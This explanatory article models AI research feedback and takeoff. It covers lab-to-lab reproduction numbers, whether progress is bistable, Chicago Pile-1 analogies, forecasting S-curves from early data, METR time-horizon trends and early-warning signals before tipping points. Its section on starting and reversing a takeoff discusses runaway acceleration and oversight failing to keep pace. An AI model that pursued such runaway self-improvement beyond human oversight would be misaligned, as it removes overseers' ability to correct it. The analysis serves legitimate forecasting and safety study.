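He distinguishes local acceleration, in which the elasticity is above 1 at present, from lasting acceleration, in which it stays above 1 by some margin however advanced the technology becomes. Cubic autocatalysis meets the local definition until half conversion, but it can never meet the lasting one because its raw material runs out. No other process with a ceiling can meet the lasting definition either. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*,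 also say that accelerating growth is in practice always one part of an S-curve. Lasting acceleration is therefore a property of an idealised law, and only local acceleration could ever be measured.

### Feedback between laboratories

Several feedback loops can sustain acceleration together even if none could alone. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suggest adding up the returns of three loops, which run through software, chip technology and chip production. They estimate that, if people do nothing to slow progress, the chance of sustained acceleration is about 50% with software alone, 75% with software and chip technology, and 90% with all three. They call these figures very rough.

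*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simple addition with a general condition for networks of research fields and includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a mathematical singularity within six years.

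Burtsev applies the same idea to laboratories that learn from each other. Each laboratory has its own reproduction number, K₁₁ for the first and K₂₂ for the second. K₁₂ measures how strongly an improvement at the second laboratory speeds up research at the first, and K₂₁ is the effect in the other direction. If both laboratories are below 1 on their own, they are jointly above 1 when

K₁₂K₂₁ > (1 − K₁₁)(1 − K₂₂)

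Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and the transfer from each to the other is 0.4. An improvement worth 1 unit at one laboratory then leads to 0.7 units there and 0.4 at the other, or 1.1 in total. The next two rounds bring 1.21 and 1.33 units. If the laboratories stopped sharing, the series would be 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34, and the effect would fade.

The condition can hold only if improvements travel in both directions. If the second laboratory copies the first but gives nothing back, K₁₂ is zero and the condition fails, however much the second gains. For larger networks, the joint reproduction number is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of K values. This is the factor by which improvements across the network eventually multiply each round.

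Burtsev compares three invented networks, all based on the scenario with a gain of 3. Research effort is relative to that scenario, and the times are for the first member of each network to reach AGI and ASI.

| Network | Research effort | Delay (years) | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
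| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 |

The open network reaches ASI first and with the least research effort, though each member's own feedback starts below 1. Burtsev chose the strength of the transfers, so this does not show that openness would have that effect in reality. But it does mean that a company could correctly report that its own feedback was below 1 while the feedback across its industry was above 1.

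## Does AI progress have more than one steady state?

AI progress would be bistable if, with the same staff, chips and funding, it could settle in either a low state or a high one. It would return to the low state after a small push, but a larger push would move it to the high state, where it would stay. A flow reactor has such a low state before ignition. A reproduction number above 1 means that small gains in AI research grow, which doesn't establish that AI progress has a low state to escape from.

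### Knowledge does not wash out

The main objection is that no such low state exists. In the Jones-type law, efficiency keeps rising as long as anybody does research, and nothing removes published algorithms the way outflow removes chemicals from a reactor. Burtsev's model has no loss term either. In the scenario where R rises only briefly above 1, harder problems end the amplification, but the capability gained remains.

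Stopping all research would not create a low steady state, because efficiency would stay at whatever level it had reached, and a push would raise it permanently.

Even if some knowledge did decay, AI progress might not have a tipping point. Human research has driven that progress for decades and could play the same role as the uncatalysed step in the cubic reactor, which removes the tipping point when it is fast enough.

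### Two stable growth rates

The two states may be growth rates rather than levels. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth for AI labour. In the long run, efficiency grows r times as fast as the research workforce, so there are two possible rates, one for a workforce of people and one for a workforce of AI systems.

Suppose that r is 0.5, total research labour is the sum of human and AI labour, and the number of human researchers grows by 10% a year (all rates here are continuously compounded). While people do nearly all the research, efficiency grows by 5% a year. AI labour is computing power times efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. The human-paced state is stable if AI labour grows more slowly than the human workforce, because AI's share of the labour then shrinks. If AI labour grows faster, AI eventually does most of the research.

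| Growth in computing power | Growth in AI labour, people doing nearly all research | Growth in AI labour, AI doing nearly all research | Stable growth rate of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 4% | 5% (human-paced) |
| 30% | 35% | 60% | 30% (AI-paced) |

Each row has only one stable growth rate. Under these assumptions, stability switches from one rate to the other when computing power grows by 5% a year, and the two rates are never stable at once. If r is above 1, the human-paced state is unstable even without new chips, because efficiency alone grows faster than the human workforce.

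Present conditions are also far from the first row. Efficiency has been growing much faster than any research workforce is likely to grow.

### Investment that depends on results

The example becomes bistable if spending on chips responds to progress. Suppose companies expand their computing power by 30% a year when efficiency is growing by more than 15% a year, and by only 2% otherwise. Slow progress then attracts little investment and stays slow, while fast progress attracts enough investment to continue.

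A temporary boom could move AI from the slow state to the fast one, but only if it lasted long enough. Suppose AI supplies 5% of research labour when investors start funding the faster expansion in advance. If efficiency growth adjusts immediately to the workforce, efficiency growth passes 15% after about 11 years, when AI supplies 57% of research labour. If the funding ended before then, AI's share would slowly fall again. Efficiency would keep rising throughout, so the slow state means slow progress rather than low capability.

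Investment can also produce instability without a second steady state. *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) describes a business-cycle model that settles down when an investment parameter is below a critical value. Above that value, the model goes through endless booms and busts, even without outside shocks.

Another reply to the objection is that research capacity can be lost even if knowledge is not. Chips wear out, teams break up and companies abandon unfinished projects when funding stops. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, include such a loss in their equation for capital. Leaving out running costs, it is

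dK/dt = uK^ζ − wK

where K is capital, u the strength of reinvestment, w the rate at which capital wears out and ζ the returns to scale. If ζ is 2, this is the cubic reactor's law without the factor for remaining raw material. With u = 0.05 and w = 0.1 per year, the tipping point is at K = 2. Capital of 1.9 shrinks towards zero, and capital of 2.1 grows ever faster.

This equation has a stable low state but no high one, since nothing stops the growth above the tipping point. The equation also requires ζ to be above 1, so that each additional unit of capital brings in more than the last. Jafari and colleagues doubt this could continue for long. When they add rising prices for chips and power, installation costs, and limits on borrowing, capital grows at most exponentially.

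### Growth models with several equilibria

The closest published model to a bistable AI economy is in Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026). It has a low-capital state with little AI, a high-capital state with a lot of AI, and a threshold between them. The low-capital state is possible because capital wears out.

The second state comes from the way people save. AI capital does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. As the owners get richer, they want to save more and accept a lower return:

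required return = ρ/(1 + θW)

Here W is their wealth, ρ is the return they would require if they had no wealth, and θ is the strength of the extra motive to save. Over the range in which companies are still deploying AI, the return capital actually earns stays constant because AI labour and ordinary capital grow together.

Suppose capital earns 4% after depreciation and ρ is 6%. The required return equals 4% at the threshold wealth level, where θW is 0.5. Below that level, owners require more than 4%, so the economy drifts back to the low state. If wealth is above the threshold, they accept less than capital earns and keep accumulating until AI deployment reaches its limits and the return falls. If θ is zero, the required return is 6% at every level of wealth, and there is only one steady state.

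A period of excessive optimism could move the economy from the low state to the high one, which would never happen if investors priced capital correctly. If θW is 0.25, for example, investors must overestimate the return by one percentage point for the high state to be reachable. In Caballero's model, this optimism fades as evidence arrives. If it fades before capital has passed the threshold, the economy falls back to the low state, but if it fades later, share prices fall and the capital remains.

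Caballero's model supports the idea that the amount of AI capital can have two stable levels, though the model is illustrative and Caballero has not fitted it to data. The argument does not extend to AI research, because the feedback in the model works through wealth and saving, not through AI improving AI.

*Wariness and Poverty Traps* (2025) presents another growth model that has a threshold and leaves out AI research. In the model, an economy with too little capital stays poor, and the capital needed to escape poverty rises with the share of goods that machines can produce.

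*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) includes a version of its model in which AI helps to produce AI. Over a certain range of productivity, this version has several equilibria that differ in how much AI each sector uses but have the same wages, prices and total output. Beyond that range, using AI to produce AI keeps the economy growing where it would otherwise level off, and wage inequality widens. This feedback therefore does not create a second level of output in the model.

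### Bistability in human skills

Some 2026 models that couple people and AI do have folds. These models concern human abilities, and neither of the two described in detail here is a model of capability takeoff.

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, simulate people who choose between working with AI and working alone. Skills improve with unaided practice and decline with reliance on AI, so wider adoption makes working alone less rewarding. They also model an opposing effect they call crowding, in which AI users' work becomes more alike and loses value as adoption grows.

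In the simplified version of the model, with crowding proportional to adoption, two stable states are possible only if

b(1 − η) − c > 8m

Here b is the payoff of a fully skilled person working alone, η the lowest skill level as a fraction of full skill, c the strength of crowding and m the rate at which people switch at random. The left side is the effect of lost skill minus the effect of crowding. With the paper's values (b = 1, η = 0, c = 0.25 and m = 0.002), the left side is 0.75, far above the required 0.016.

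As the benefit of using AI rises, adoption stays low until the benefit reaches 0.925, where the equations predict a jump from about 5% of people to more than 99%. If the benefit then falls, adoption stays high until the benefit drops to 0.325. Lowering the benefit back to 0.9 would therefore not restore the skills people had before the jump. Frigerio and colleagues find that differences in skill between individuals can weaken this lock-in, because those who still work without AI remain more skilled than average.

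Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, model two human abilities, reasoning in new situations and accumulated knowledge. AI capability grows along a logistic curve to a ceiling that depends partly on human ability and partly on an independent term. The fold appears when AI sufficiently weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge. In their example, a stable state and an unstable one coexist while the independent term is between 8.84 and 11.98. At 11.98 they meet and vanish, and no state with a positive level of knowledge remains.

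This is a fold without two stable states. Jolakoski and colleagues chose the strength of AI's influence instead of estimating it from data, so the numbers are not predictions about real people.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a model in which human capacity has two stable levels, one of them zero. Above a critical intensity of AI assistance, zero is the model's only stable level.

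### The nuclear pile

Writers on AI takeoff often compare it to a nuclear chain reaction. In the 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes Chicago Pile-1, the stack of uranium and graphite with which Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in 1942. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that the comparison is to the moment when a pile becomes critical, not to the power of nuclear weapons.

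The key number is the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. It is a reproduction number for neutrons. Some uranium atoms also split spontaneously, which supplies new neutrons even when k is below 1. If they supply S neutrons in each generation, the number of neutrons settles at

N = S/(1 − k)

At k = 0.99 the number of neutrons levels off at 100 times S, and at k = 0.9994 it levels off at about 1,700 times S. Each time Fermi pulled the control rod out a little further, the reading rose and levelled off. At k = 1.0006 the number of neutrons kept doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold.

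Yudkowsky argues that a tiny change in k, from 0.9994 to 1.0006, can make an enormous difference. But the pile has exactly one steady state for any k below 1, and none for k above 1 until something else limits the reaction, so it is not bistable. Fermi did shut the pile down, and in this simple model, pushing the rod back to k = 0.9994 would at first make the neutrons halve about every two minutes, as fast as they had doubled.

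Yudkowsky calls the analogy inexact. Neutrons repeat the same process, while a self-improving AI has to find a new improvement each time. Fermi also set k from outside by moving the rod, whereas progress in AI can change AI's own reproduction number.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online companion to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a pile with a similar property. If some unknown effect had raised k as the neutrons multiplied, the reaction might have sped up faster than people could respond. Such a pile could also have a tipping point, with k below 1 when there were few neutrons and above 1 when there were many. A burst of neutrons could then start a runaway reaction without anyone moving the control rod.

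AI differs from even this pile because human research keeps raising capability while R is below 1. If R rises with capability, AI can reach the threshold without a push.

### Starting and reversing a takeoff

A small push can decide the outcome in a bistable system, but if AI research has no stable low state, it mainly changes when takeoff happens. An unexpected discovery would bring takeoff forward and a short pause would delay it, but neither would determine whether it happened. A temporary investment boom could do that only if some feedback, such as the one between results and funding, were strong enough to make the system bistable.

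Bistability would also make a takeoff harder to reverse, since extinguishing an ignited reactor requires turning it back well past the setting at which it ignited. Even without bistability, restoring earlier conditions might not restore the earlier speed of progress, because efficiency would have improved and the old number of chips could run a larger AI workforce.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives a way to calculate how much more. Suppose AI does all the research and a company gradually diverts AI researchers to other work, such as safety. The share still working on capabilities is (A/A₀)^(−γ), where A₀ is the efficiency at the start and γ sets how fast the diversion grows. The feedback exponent then becomes

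p = 1 + λ(1 − γ) − β

Growth is faster than exponential if γ is below 1 − 1/r, exponential if γ equals it, and slower if γ is above it. With the paper's central values, this threshold is 0.279. Keeping growth exponential would then require diverting 47% of AI researchers once efficiency had risen tenfold, and 85% once it had risen a thousandfold.

The same formula applies to a company that waits and then tries to slow down. With computing power unchanged, diverting 47% of its AI researchers after a tenfold gain in efficiency would return the relative growth rate to its starting value. Switching off 47% of the chips would do the same. The model has no hysteresis, because the growth rate depends only on current efficiency and current labour, but the company needs a larger cut the longer it waits. Slower growth would not guarantee that oversight kept up, because that depends on a separate equation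 in the paper. It also would not undo the tenfold gain in efficiency, which anyone with the algorithms could still use.

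## Can early data show where an S-curve will bend?

Early readings of a growing quantity are good evidence of how fast it will grow in the near future, much weaker evidence of when its growth will peak, and almost no evidence of how high it will go.

Two logistic curves can both start at 1 with a growth constant of 1 per unit of time but have ceilings of 100 and 10,000.

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Gap |
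|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.72 | 2% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 6% |
| 3 | 16.9 | 20.0 | 19% |
| 4 | 35.5 | 54.3 | 53% |
| 5 | 60 | 146 | 144% |

At t = 2, a hundredfold difference in the ceiling changes the reading by only 6%. An observer who doesn't know the growth constant can't use even that difference, because an exponential with a constant of 0.97 and no ceiling also reaches 6.9 at t = 2.

The turning point is easier to forecast than the ceiling because its timing depends on the logarithm of the ceiling. The two curves are steepest at t = 4.6 and t = 9.2, so each tenfold increase in the ceiling delays the turning point by about 2.3 time units.

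A quantity N with ceiling K grows at a relative rate of k(1 − N/K), so before the bend, the only sign of the ceiling is a small drop in that rate below k. Suppose an observer knows k and can measure the growth rate to within 2% of k. When N is 1% of K, the drop is too small to detect, and the data are consistent with no ceiling. When N reaches 10% of K, the observer can place the ceiling between about 8 and 12.5 times the present level.

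### Fits to unfinished curves

In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) tried to forecast the peak of COVID-19 in Spain. The standard epidemic model divides people into susceptible, infected and removed, and they added a group for people in confinement. They used Bayesian statistics to find the range of parameter values that fit the Spanish data.

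New infections were already slowing, but the fit could not show when they would peak, or even whether the lockdown was strong enough to produce a peak. Forecasts were reliable only for a short time ahead. Beyond that, the range of possible paths widened extremely fast. The same thing happened with error-free synthetic data, so better reporting would not have solved the problem.

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose new infections would add 50% a day to the number of infected people if everyone were exposed, and 10% of infected people recover each day. A lockdown gradually lowers the share of people exposed, towards 18% in one country and 22% in another. The epidemic shrinks once that share falls below 20%.

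| Day | Infected, exposure falling to 18% | Infected, exposure falling to 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,210 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 2,840 | 3,560 |
| 30 | 3,640 | 5,490 |
| 100 | 2,220 | 13,400 |

By day 10, growth has slowed from 40% a day to about 14% in the first country and 15% in the second. The first country's epidemic peaks on day 37. The second country's epidemic keeps growing until the virus runs short of people to infect.

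In a statement from Spain's national research council, CSIC (2020), Castro and colleagues compared this sensitivity to that of the weather, where nearly identical starting conditions diverge exponentially. They warned that a model which reproduces the past may still fail to predict the future, and recommended forecasting only the probabilities of different outcomes.

Launer's pressure readings from the permanganate reaction allow a similar test. The relative growth rate rose slightly, from 0.79 per minute between the readings of 3.0 and 11.1 cm to 0.82 per minute between 11.1 and 20.6 cm. A logistic curve's relative growth rate only falls, so no logistic curve can pass through all three readings. By the third, the pressure had reached a third of its final value without any sign of a ceiling.

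Growth had slowed by the next reading, 34.8 cm. A logistic curve through the last three of these readings has a ceiling of 66 cm, fairly close to the true final value of 60.2 cm. But moving the time of the 20.6 cm reading by two seconds changes the estimate to 56 or 86 cm, depending on the direction. The timing forecast was much worse. The curve reaches 63 cm within three minutes, but the reaction switched to a slower step and was still at 42.4 cm more than 18 minutes later.

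Early forecasts can work when the ceiling is estimated from something other than the early growth data. A chemist can often calculate it from the amount of starting material. In 1956 the American geologist M. King Hubbert used estimates of the total recoverable oil to forecast when US production would peak. He forecast a peak around 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it was 200 billion. Production peaked in 1970, but it passed that level in 2018 after new drilling methods opened up shale oil.

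There is no comparable estimate of the total for AI. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the best possible software is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. If software efficiency followed a logistic curve and doubled every three months at first, the turning point would come more than eight years later at the high end of that range than at the low end.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known series for extrapolating AI progress is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve to their results:

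probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This logistic curve describes one model's results at one time, so it doesn't imply that progress over the years is S-shaped.

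METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
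| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time is shorter for more recent models, but it also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's new task set lowered the estimate for one GPT-4 version by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. For models before 2023, METR had to reuse the old estimates.

The uncertainty is largest for the best models. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729 minutes. Only 31 of the test's tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range covers 13 months of progress. Opus 4.6 could already do most of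 the test's longest tasks at least some of the time, so there were few failures to help estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

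The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. However, if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, that bias could change the slope.

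Equal steps in the horizon may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This could explain part of the faster trend. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 2.7 months, mostly within the easy range. It then doubled every 3.7 months until Opus 4.5 in November 2025. This comparison uses only three models, but the later pace is still nearly twice the original one.

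### Exponential, faster than exponential or S-shaped?

For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. It rejected a logistic curve because growth showed no sign of slowing, and noted that fitting one to early data alone can give very different ceilings.

The comparison with a hyperbola excludes only an extreme kind of faster-than-exponential growth. In the simplest hyperbola, the feedback exponent p is 2 and the doubling time halves with every doubling. The doubling time of METR's time horizon has roughly halved while the horizon rose about 200-fold, from GPT-4's 3.6 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours. That gives a p of about 1.13, though p would differ on another scale of capability. A single change in 2024 from one exponential to a steeper one would produce much the same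 data.

The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours that is doubling every 3.6 months, and extends it in three ways.

| Months later | S-shaped, ceiling of 1,000 hours | Exponential | Faster than exponential, p = 1.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38 hours | 38 hours | 42 hours |
| 12 | 112 hours | 121 hours | 187 hours |
| 24 | 566 hours | 1,219 hours | 14,000 hours |

After six months the forecasts differ by about 10%, while the top of the range for Opus 4.6 alone was more than twelve times the bottom. After two years the differences would be obvious, if METR could still find tasks long enough to measure them. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the concept will still apply to tasks that long, because people usually split projects of several months into shorter pieces. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size.

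The choice of tasks also matters. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's series with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. METR's main series uses well-specified tasks that a computer can score, and real work is messier. In a separate test in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Exponential growth on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence about the growth of research judgement.

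### Other causes of a change in trend

The doubling time can shorten even if AI is not improving itself. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, suggests that the faster trend comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for correct results. Reinforcement learning works especially well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

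Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so companies could expand it much faster than their total computing power, but only for a while. If it started at 1% of the total and grew tenfold every six months while the total doubled, it would use all the available computing power after 17 months and could then grow only as fast as the total. The essay predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, perhaps back to a seven-month doubling time, but this hadn't happened by November 2026.

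The effect of reinforcement learning was not obvious at first. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments that scaling it up might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. He put the horizon's doubling time at 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 before that, so progress had sped up, but without a very large jump.

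METR's original report had already suggested that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. Data published in January 2026 confirmed it. The early fit was successful, but it estimated a growth rate rather than a turning point.

A return to the old trend would also take time to detect. If the doubling time went from 3.6 months back to seven, the horizon would be half the forecast value after about seven and a half months. A gap that size can easily fall within one model's error bar, so forecasters would need readings from several models.

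In spring 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered a possible further acceleration. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, its Claude Mythos model represented about six months of progress in two. Todd gave four possible explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.
- Anthropic had made an unusually large, one-time increase in training compute.
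- Models were learning general skills that work on tasks of any length.
- AI was already making Anthropic's researchers much faster.

He found the first two most plausible. They predict a return to the earlier growth rate, while the other two predict continued acceleration. A single high reading is consistent with all four, so evidence about the cause has to come from elsewhere, such as the company records METR examined for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

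### How forecasts have fared

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. Some results are now available. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own.

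| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

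Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the pace it described.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving an unsolved problem such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

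He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a point halfway between that trend and the older one. He had also treated equal differences in test scores as equal amounts of progress. On a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Near the top of a test, the odds of a correct answer are more informative than the score because odds have no upper limit. Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath, 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, implied that the odds would rise about 69-fold in four years. The actual odds rose about 24-fold in the first nine months of 2026. FrontierMath's curve now has to flatten because no score can exceed 100%, so the flattening alone would not show that AI is nearing a limit.

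The results favour extrapolating the recent growth rate over expecting a return to the older one, at least over a year or so. They don't test forecasts of a turning point, because all of these quantities were still rising. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may still prove too high.

Cotra had a similar experience forecasting the 50% time horizon. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by early March she expected more than 100 hours by year-end. METR's November figure of about a working week, measured on a different set of tasks, is close to the top of her January range and well below her March estimate.

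## Do fluctuations change before a system tips?

Before some abrupt changes, the scatter of readings around their trend changes. Near a fold, the point where a stable state disappears, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. This effect, called critical slowing down, appeals to forecasters because they can look for it without knowing the growth law or its constants.

### Why recovery slows

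Suppose that a system is resting at a stable fixed point when something pushes it a small distance y away. It returns at a speed proportional to y:

dy/dt = −cy

Here c is the recovery rate. Half the disturbance disappears in about six weeks when c is 0.5 per month, and in about seven months when c is 0.1 per month.

In the general equation for a fold, dx/dt = m + x², m is negative until the system reaches the fold. The slope of the right-hand side at the stable fixed point is −2√(−m), which gives

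c = 2√(−m)

The recovery rate therefore falls to zero at the fold. Because of the square root, much of the decline comes late, and c halves only after the system has covered three quarters of the distance to the fold.

Nobody has to push the system deliberately, since random disturbances do so all the time. Suppose they add variance at a constant rate σ². Recovery removes variance at 2c times its current level, so the two balance when

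variance = σ²/(2c)

By the next reading, a deviation has shrunk to e^(−cΔ) of its size, where Δ is the interval between readings. That fraction is also the correlation between successive readings:

ρ = e^(−cΔ)

As c falls to zero, the fluctuations grow and ρ approaches 1.

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011) reproduces a 2009 review in which Marten Scheffer and colleagues collected evidence for these signals from several fields. According to the review, c typically starts to fall while the system is still far from the fold, and the most direct way to measure c is to give the system a small, deliberate push. Experiments with lasers and neurons had already confirmed the slowing under controlled conditions.

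The table shows how large the effect can be in the cubic reactor that ignites at a residence time of 5.60 hours. It applies the formulas to the reactor's low state, assuming random disturbances of constant strength.

| Residence time (hours) | Converted | Recovery rate c (per hour) | Half-life of a disturbance (hours) | Variance compared with first row | Correlation of hourly readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
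| 2 | 2.0% | 0.47 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 4.6% | 0.17 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 6.8% | 0.087 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 0.92 |
| 5.54 | 9.8% | 0.024 | 29 | 20 | 0.98 |

Conversion stays below 10% throughout, but the variance rises 20-fold. With enough readings, an operator could notice the change without knowing either rate constant.

An autocatalytic reaction in a closed flask speeds up without the warning sign of slower recovery from small disturbances, because it starts next to an unstable fixed point, where such disturbances grow instead of dying out.

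### Yeast, bacteria and a lake

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) tested the theory on yeast in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell, so each one benefits from sugar its neighbours have released. Growth per cell is about 40% faster at medium densities than at low ones. Every day the experimenters moved a small part of each culture into fresh medium and discarded the rest, which removed cells much as a reactor's outflow removes catalyst. A dilution factor of 750 means they kept one part in 750.

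The researchers first located the fold by starting cultures at many densities under eight dilution factors. At a factor of 250, the populations always survived. Between 500 and 1,600, large populations survived and small ones died out, and at higher factors every population collapsed. The researchers then tested how fragile the populations had become by exposing them to a one-day salt shock. Those at low dilution factors recovered, while others died out even though their dilution factor was still well short of the fold.

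To measure the fluctuations, Dai and colleagues followed at least 46 replicate populations for five days after they had settled. Closer to the fold, the standard deviation more than doubled, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose more than fourfold. Both began to rise at a dilution factor of around 1,000. The correlation time, 1/c, began to rise later, at about 1,200, and went from less than two days to more than a week.

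These numbers roughly fit the theory, since a 3.5-fold fall in c should raise the standard deviation about 1.9-fold. Dai and colleagues found no systematic change in skewness, another proposed signal, although some theorists had expected the fluctuations to become lopsided near a fold.

The replicates were essential. Five daily readings of a single population could never have established a correlation time of a week.

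In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) studied cyanobacteria, which need light for photosynthesis but are damaged when it is too strong. A dense population protects itself by shading, but it loses this protection as it thins, so the population collapses above a critical light level. As the light approached that level, the cyanobacteria recovered more slowly from small disturbances, and the correlation in their natural fluctuations rose. *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* reports that light-stressed cyanobacteria also show hysteresis, as expected of a system with two stable states.

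Even in this controlled setting, chance made it impossible to predict when a population would collapse. Veraart and colleagues suggest instead using the signals to rank systems from resilient to fragile.

The largest test took place in a lake full of small fish, which also held 39 adult largemouth bass, a predator. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, added 12 more bass in July 2008 and another 30 in June and July 2009. The bass bred and the small fish declined, which in turn changed the plankton. A nearby lake that already had many bass served as a comparison.

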